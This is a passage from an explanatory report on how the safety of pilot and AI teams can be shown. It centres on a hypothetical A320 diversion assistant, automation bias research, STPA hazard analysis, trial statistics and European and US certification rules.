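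Having several sensors doesn't solve this if one cause can affect them all. Air France 447 had three airspeed probes, and ice disrupted more than one of them. The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS software, which moved the tail to push the nose down, relied on only one at a time. In two accidents that sensor's reading was wrong, and Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the crews were unable to overcome the effects.

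One remedy is to compare independent measurements. Boeing's revised MCAS reads both sensors and does not act if their readings differ too much. Some airliners can estimate airspeed from the angle of attack and other data when the probes fail. An assistant could compare a weather report with the wind the aircraft measures and withhold its ranking if the two conflict. For airport services or space on the ground, there may be only one source, and the crew then has to ask someone.

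In Skitka's later research with students, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Mosier and colleagues found in 2001 that the bias also persisted in professional crews, including the phantom memories of an engine fire. Training about automation bias reduced the students' commission errors but not their omission errors. In the professional crews, neither the training nor a prompt to verify made a measurable difference. A colleague who looks at the same display doesn't provide an independent check, so the pilot monitoring would probably help more by consulting a different source, such as the tower, while the pilot flying reads the assistant's table.

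### Responsibility for following or rejecting advice

The captain is responsible for the flight. A pilot who follows a valid TCAS collision-avoidance command has done what the law requires, and once the aircraft leaves its clearance to comply, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from the other affected aircraft. No comparable rule covers a pilot who follows a recommendation about which airport to use.

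A captain could therefore be blamed for following bad advice without checking it, or for rejecting good advice that investigators can later read in the recordings. Rejecting good advice may look worse in hindsight, which would give pilots a reason to follow advice they doubt.

Some evidence of this pressure comes from medicine. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults in 2021 to judge doctors in hypothetical malpractice cases. When an AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Judges and aviation authorities may reason differently from the public, but pilots might expect the same treatment.

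The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly control. Her examples include Air France 447. The term fits a captain who is accountable for advice when the display did not show that the advice was based on incomplete data.

One proposed remedy is to make pilots more aware of their accountability. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But in the 1998 experiment, instructions that made pilots accountable had no significant effect. Only the pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation did better. Careful pilots may feel more accountable, so this result doesn't show that stricter liability would make other pilots check more.

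Another remedy is to share responsibility with those who can prevent the error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, attributes automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and includes a case study of Airbus and Boeing. By that reasoning, the manufacturer should be responsible for a display that hides the age of a report, and the airline for training that omits the assistant's limits. New EU product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026. They concern compensation for injured people and don't determine whether a pilot acted properly.

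European aviation law already protects staff who report honest mistakes, with exceptions such as gross negligence. Airlines could extend this protection to pilots who reject advice and give a reason at the time, even one as short as "newer report, runway dry". That reason would be better evidence for investigators than a pilot's later memory, which is unreliable, as the phantom engine fires show. Writing it down during an emergency would distract pilots, so saying it aloud for the cockpit voice recorder is more practical.

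## How the safety of a pilot and AI team is shown

Before an airline flies with an AI assistant, the manufacturer has to show that crews will fly safely with it, even when its advice is wrong. Most of the evidence for conventional avionics is about the equipment, but the evidence for an AI assistant also has to cover the pilots, because the same bad recommendation can delay a flight by a few minutes or cause a crash, depending on how they respond.

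A hypothetical diversion assistant for an Airbus A320 proposes up to three airports and leaves the choice and the flying to the two pilots. It includes a learned model that uses weather and runway reports to predict how well the aircraft will brake after landing.

### The task and its limits

In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask what task a system supports, which decisions it may influence, where its operating domain ends and which uses are off limits. For the diversion assistant, the manufacturer might answer:

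- Task: propose airports when a passenger is ill, the weather deteriorates or the destination closes.
- Aircraft and region: undamaged A320s in Europe.
- Phase of flight: cruise and early descent, above 10,000 feet.
- Data: runway reports less than an hour old.
- Off limits: fires, engine failures and structural damage.

These limits determine what the evidence has to cover. Leaving out engine failures saves a lot of testing, but a crew with a failed engine is likely to want help choosing an airport. If the assistant still lists airports, some pilots will use the list. The manufacturer therefore has to either make the assistant withhold the list after an engine failure or test it for engine failures.

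The next step is to look for hazards. For the airport tower assistant described earlier, Kirwan and colleagues drew a diagram of what the controller and the AI each do over time, then asked what would happen if a procedure, the equipment, the surroundings or a person departed from the plan. In one scenario, unannounced flying-school aircraft appeared on the radar but not in the assistant's sequence. The diversion assistant would have a similar gap if an airport closed a runway and told pilots by radio before it issued a notice. Each analysis took one to five days, much less time than a simulator trial.

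### How the crew changes the severity

Aircraft certification requires failures with more severe effects to be rarer. EASA's guidance on CS 25.1309, the specification on system safety for large aeroplanes, allows a "major" failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion.

The manufacturer can't rate the severity of an AI assistant's error without knowing when crews will notice it and what they can still do at that point. Suppose the assistant recommends Airport A, whose 7,000-foot runway is too wet for the aircraft to stop on. If the pilots notice this in cruise, they choose Airport B and lose a minute. If they notice on final approach, they have to go around, perhaps with little fuel left. If they never notice, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway.

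A rough calculation shows how reliably the crew must catch the AI's dangerous recommendations. Suppose that crews divert once in 1,000 flight hours and that one diversion recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous. A dangerous recommendation then appears once in a million flight hours. If every one the crew misses causes a catastrophe, the crew can miss at most one in 1,000 for the team to meet the target of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. Pilots in the 1998 experiment on automation bias missed about 55 per cent of silent automation failures. At that rate, catastrophes would be about 550 times as frequent as the target allows.

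EASA's guidance lets a manufacturer count a crew's corrective action as a safeguard only if pilots can take that action in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why manufacturers should test whether pilots can counter an automation error before relying on them to do so. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted nose-down movement caused by the MCAS software. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the faulty sensor that could cause it, so the test pilots didn't face the other warnings that the same fault set off in the accidents.

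A test of the diversion assistant could have the same flaw. If the experimenters tell pilots that Airport A is unsuitable and time how long they take to choose another, the test measures only the easy part of the task. The test should start with the outdated runway report and leave the pilots to discover the problem.

### One unsafe recommendation in STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding how accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. It suits an AI assistant that can give bad advice without any part failing. Analysts define the losses and hazards, diagram who controls what, identify unsafe control actions and work out how each could come about. A control action can be unsafe because it is not taken, is taken in the wrong conditions or at the wrong time, or stops too soon or lasts too long.

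For the diversion assistant, the analysis might start like this:

- Loss: people die or suffer injuries.
- Hazard: the aircraft lands on a runway on which it cannot stop.
- Control structure: airports and weather services send reports to the assistant, the assistant advises the crew, and the crew flies the aircraft. The crew can also call the tower.
- Unsafe advisory action: the assistant recommends Airport A when its runway is too wet for the aircraft to stop.

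Strictly speaking, the recommendation is information and the crew's decision to land is the control action. Treating the recommendation as a control action is still useful because it keeps the analysis from ending at "pilot error". The table shows five ways the unsafe recommendation could arise or get past the crew.

| Cause | Safety constraint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rain began after the latest runway report | Exclude A if rain has started since the report | Replays of past storms with the original report times |
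| The report describes A's other runway | Match every report to a runway and direction | A software test for every runway in the database |
| The learned model overestimates braking in standing water | Let a separate stopping-distance calculation reject A | Tests on wet landings that were not in the training data |
| The data link fails and an old ranking stays on the screen | Remove the ranking when the link fails | Engineers cut the link in a simulator |
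| The pilots see "wet" but assume that a top-ranked airport must be suitable | Show the stopping margin beside the airport's name | Trials in which crews receive the bad recommendation |

Engineers can produce most of the evidence for the first four rows without pilots, but not for the last. STPA also doesn't estimate how often any of this will happen.

According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, analysts using STPA and similar methods lack a good account of when a particular kind of AI will fail and how people will fail when they work with it. For example, they know that pilots can become complacent but can't predict which designs will cause it. The paper suggests simulations that last months instead of days, which would be expensive but could reveal habits that form slowly.

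### Checking the data and the model

EASA calls the evidence about how developers trained and tested a model "learning assurance". EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to provide this evidence. For the project, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied whether a model generalises to new cases, whether its data are complete and representative, and whether it is robust.

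To test whether the braking model generalises, its developers should keep data from whole airports and a whole winter out of training. If they keep out random landings instead, the model may have trained on another aircraft's landing on the same runway ten minutes earlier, and the test will be too easy.

Representative data are hard to get, even when many landings have been recorded. When a pilot brakes gently on a long runway, the aircraft slows gradually even if the surface is dry. A model that learns from such landings may mistake gentle braking for a slippery runway. The developers need to identify the landings in which the tyres reached the limit of their grip, and there may be few of these.

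Robustness means that small changes in the input don't cause unreasonable changes in the output. If the wind changes by one knot, the predicted stopping distance should change only slightly. Such a small change can still reverse the ranking of two nearly tied airports, which isn't necessarily a fault of the model.

### Trials with crews

The European rule CS 25.1302 covers equipment that flight crews use and calls for clear information, predictable behaviour and a design that helps pilots manage foreseeable errors. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, controls and displays have to suit people in normal, degraded and emergency conditions. The US has a corresponding rule. Neither rule was written for an AI model whose reasoning the pilot can't follow, but both apply to what the pilot sees and does.

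A trial of the diversion assistant should use crews of two, since that is how airlines will use it, and compare them with crews using today's tools. Some of the assistant's recommendations should be wrong, and the pilots shouldn't know which. The experimenters should record whether each crew noticed the error, whether it found a safe alternative, and how much fuel was left when it did.

No regulator has yet accepted such evidence for a comparable assistant. When the UK Civil Aviation Authority reviewed SafeTeam's predictor of unstable approaches, it asked for simulator studies with pilots of varied backgrounds and experience. The authority considered it too early to take a regulatory position and expected a formal review closer to live trials.

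A trial of a pilot and AI team also tests the crew's training. Pilots who took part in HAIKU's simulations said they would want specialised training. If crews in a trial spend two days learning to question the diversion assistant, but airline crews later get half an hour on a tablet, the trial's results don't apply to the airline. The manufacturer therefore has to specify the training as a condition of safe use.

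### What the HAIKU requirements revealed

According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a crew can take 12 to 15 minutes to find a new airport when the weather closes both the destination and the alternate. COMBI, HAIKU's diversion assistant, calculates up to three options in less than a minute, and the crew can question its selection. The time saved is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the crew still needs time to check the options.

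HAIKU's 165 human-factors requirements are questions that a design team has to answer with evidence. They cover eight areas, from early design to the airline's readiness to use the system, and 51 of them overlap with EASA's guidance. (The paper's own breakdown adds up to 167.) The largest area, with 44 requirements, concerns whether people can understand the situation and the AI's assessments. Thirteen requirements deal with errors and failures. HAIKU covers more than EASA partly because it includes staffing, pay and user acceptance, which can determine whether pilots use a system as intended.

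A review typically took the design team a full day. For FOCUS, the assistant for startled pilots, the review raised 27 issues, including how to show whether the assistant was on and whether its highlights would interfere with other alerts in an emergency. The team also considered how a pilot directed from one instrument to the next could keep an overview of the emergency. The changes included measuring workload and searching systematically for ways the assistant could fail. For COMBI, the review helped the team refine the division of roles and how pilots make sense of the advice.

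The 27 issues show that reviewers can use the questions to find gaps in an early design, while it is still easy to change. It is unclear whether all 165 questions are necessary, because no second team reviewed the same prototype with only EASA's guidance. Many questions about training and organisation also couldn't be answered at such an early stage.

### What 32 or 300 trials can establish

Suppose a crew misses a dangerous recommendation with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent crews all catch it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

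p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 32 crews are tested and none misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 8.9 per cent. With 300 crews and no misses, it is about 1 per cent, the same as in the earlier estimate for 300 flights without an accident. A single miss raises the bound to about 14 per cent for 32 crews and 1.6 per cent for 300.

The earlier calculation allowed crews to miss at most one dangerous recommendation in 1,000. After 32 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be up to 89 times that limit, and after 300 it could still be up to ten times the limit. Showing that crews meet the limit would take about 3,000 crews without a miss.

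A rate of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours is too low to test directly. The test would require about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft 1,000 years if each flew 3,000 hours a year.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If a manufacturer has ten crews fly 30 scenarios each, the 300 trials are not independent, because a careful crew is careful in most of its scenarios and any crew becomes suspicious after it catches the first bad recommendation. If results within a crew have a correlation of 0.2, a standard correction reduces the 300 trials to the equivalent of about 44 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 6.6 per cent.

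The same arithmetic applies to the braking model. If it makes no dangerous error in 10,000 test landings, the upper bound on its rate of dangerous errors is 0.03 per cent. But if only 40 of those landings were in standing water, the bound for standing water is 7.2 per cent, and the crew most needs the model to be right on those landings.

Even a very large trial covers only the errors the experimenters thought of. For example, if three thousand crews catch an outdated runway report, that is little evidence of what crews would do if the assistant confused two airports with similar names.

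### What else can support the claim

The system's design can make the safety claim depend less on pilots. The manufacturer could add a conventional program that calculates the stopping distance from the aircraft's performance data and removes any airport where the margin is too small. If the learned part proposes a dangerous runway once in 1,000 diversions and the program misses one in 1,000 of those, a dangerous recommendation reaches the crew once in a million diversions.

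That figure assumes that the learned model and the check fail independently. If 5 per cent of the dangerous proposals come from a false runway report that also makes the check fail, one gets through about once every 20,000 diversions, 50 times as often. Giving the check its own source of runway data may therefore do more for safety than improving the learned model.

An independent check also makes the rest of the demonstration easier. If the crew never sees an unsuitable airport, an error by the learned part causes delay or inconvenience. The manufacturer can then justify rating that error as less severe without claiming that pilots will catch it.

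Analysis can cover more cases than any trial. Engineers may be able to prove that a simple check rejects every runway shorter than the distance it calculates, for every weight and wind in the operating domain. The proof doesn't show that the reports the check relies on are true or that its formula is right. Conventional certification has a similar limit. Engineers apply stricter development and testing to software whose failure would have worse consequences, but they don't assign the software a failure probability.

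Service data can test these assumptions. An airline could first run the assistant in the background without showing crews its advice. At one diversion per 1,000 hours, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would provide about 3,000 diversions a year. If none had a dangerous recommendation, the upper bound on the rate of such recommendations would be about one in 1,000 diversions. Ordinary landings would test the braking model far more often, though mostly on dry runways. Because crews wouldn't see the advice, the airline would have to study how they respond to it separately.

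Monitoring has to continue once crews can see the advice. EASA wants authorities to ask how an organisation will detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. The UK authority's review for SafeTeam found that another of the project's assistants, which helps air traffic controllers foresee complex traffic, had no way to detect when its forecasts were becoming less reliable.

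The airline could compare the diversion assistant's braking predictions with actual braking and record how often crews reject its advice. A falling rejection rate could mean that the assistant has improved or that crews have stopped checking its advice. Including occasional bad recommendations in simulator training would help to show which is happening. The airline and manufacturer should also agree in advance which results would make them switch the assistant off, because that decision is harder once crews depend on it.

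### Binding rules in Europe

An assistant built into the aircraft must meet existing airworthiness law. Certification specifications such as CS 25.1302 bind the manufacturer once EASA includes them in an aircraft's certification basis, although they are not themselves laws.

Tablet applications are instead covered by the rules for air operations, which allow them only if a malfunction or misuse would have at most a minor effect. This gives the maker of a diversion app a strong incentive to claim that pilots will catch the app's mistakes, so authorities have one more reason to demand a test of that claim.

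The EU AI Act affects aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amended the EU's main aviation safety law, the Basic Regulation. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. These requirements include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 doesn't itself set new tests for makers of cockpit assistants.

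*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation, describes the same approach for several sectors with their own safety laws. Those laws will incorporate the corresponding requirements "in due course". The regulation also narrows the term "safety component". Its recitals, which explain the law, exclude systems that serve only purposes such as user assistance or convenience, and base the classification on the provider's intended purpose.

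A manufacturer would find it hard to defend describing a diversion assistant as user assistance if the assistant is supposed to keep crews away from runways that are too short, because preventing harm is part of its purpose. The airworthiness rules would apply however the manufacturer described it.

The AI Act does not generally ban large language models from safety-critical systems, although *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* states that it does. A language model would still have to meet the requirements for such systems, which may be difficult. EASA includes language models in its AI roadmap, but Issue 02 of the Concept Paper doesn't cover them.

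### Guidance and proposals

EASA's Concept Papers don't have the force of law. In Issue 02, EASA writes that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it doesn't guarantee approval. The paper still matters in practice because EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which deals with a specific issue in one certification project. Proposed Issue 03 is still a draft. The consultation is over, but EASA has yet to consolidate the text.

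In separate rulemaking, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in November 2025, which sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The title given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) shows that the package, which is still a proposal, also includes acceptable means of compliance and guidance material.

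A second NPA is supposed to apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the rulemaking task, lists initial airworthiness, air operations and aircrew among the regulations to amend. All three could apply to a diversion assistant, because they cover its design, the airline's procedures and the pilots' training. When consultation on the first proposal opened, Unmanned Airspace reported that the second would follow in 2026. Ryan reported on 10 September 2026 that the comment period for the first had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second. There was no sign of a later decision by early October.

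The drafts may still change how EASA treats overreliance. In slides from November 2025, Waller shows it moving from the ethics objectives to the human factors objectives. That would be sensible, because a manufacturer can measure overreliance in a trial.

### The FAA and industry standards

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, which adds no requirements to existing US rules. The FAA intends to work within those rules, start with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. It also distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. A fixed model is much easier to assess, because the model used in flight is the one the engineers tested.

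*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* notes that the FAA, in its roadmap, focuses more on safety than on human factors and opposes personifying AI, while EASA has written objectives for AI that shares tasks and negotiates with pilots. This difference may matter little in practice for the diversion assistant, since both authorities need evidence that the crew can use it safely.

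The main industry standard is unfinished. EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, is developing it with its US-based counterpart, SAE International, as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month SAE International (2025) was aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

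The working group is preparing a separate report on human factors with the same target date. A manufacturer could therefore follow ED-324 closely and still have to show by other means that pilots will notice when the diversion assistant is wrong. Even after EUROCAE and SAE publish the standard, it won't bind anyone unless EASA and the FAA accept it as a way of complying with their rules.
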